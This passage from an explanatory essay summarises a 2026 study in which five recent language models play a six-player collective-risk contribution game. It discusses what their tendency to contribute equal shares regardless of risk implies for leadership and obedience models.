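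Newer versions have since replaced every OpenAI, Anthropic and Google model used in the message and leadership experiments. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested a more recent group: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have kept.

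Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed at zero risk, although this could only lose them money. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy paid more at a given risk, but they still contributed about the same amount. When the prompt stated that only their own cash mattered, most contributed less at zero risk. Under that prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and a fair share at high risk.

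The obedience constraint assumes that a follower compares what it would earn by following with what it would earn otherwise. Most of these models don't seem to act on that comparison, even when they can make it. If one of them cooperated after a leader's appeal, it might have cooperated anyway, or it might have treated the appeal as another hint to split the burden equally. The players in this experiment had no leader and couldn't send messages, and there seems to be no comparable test of talk or leadership on models this recent.
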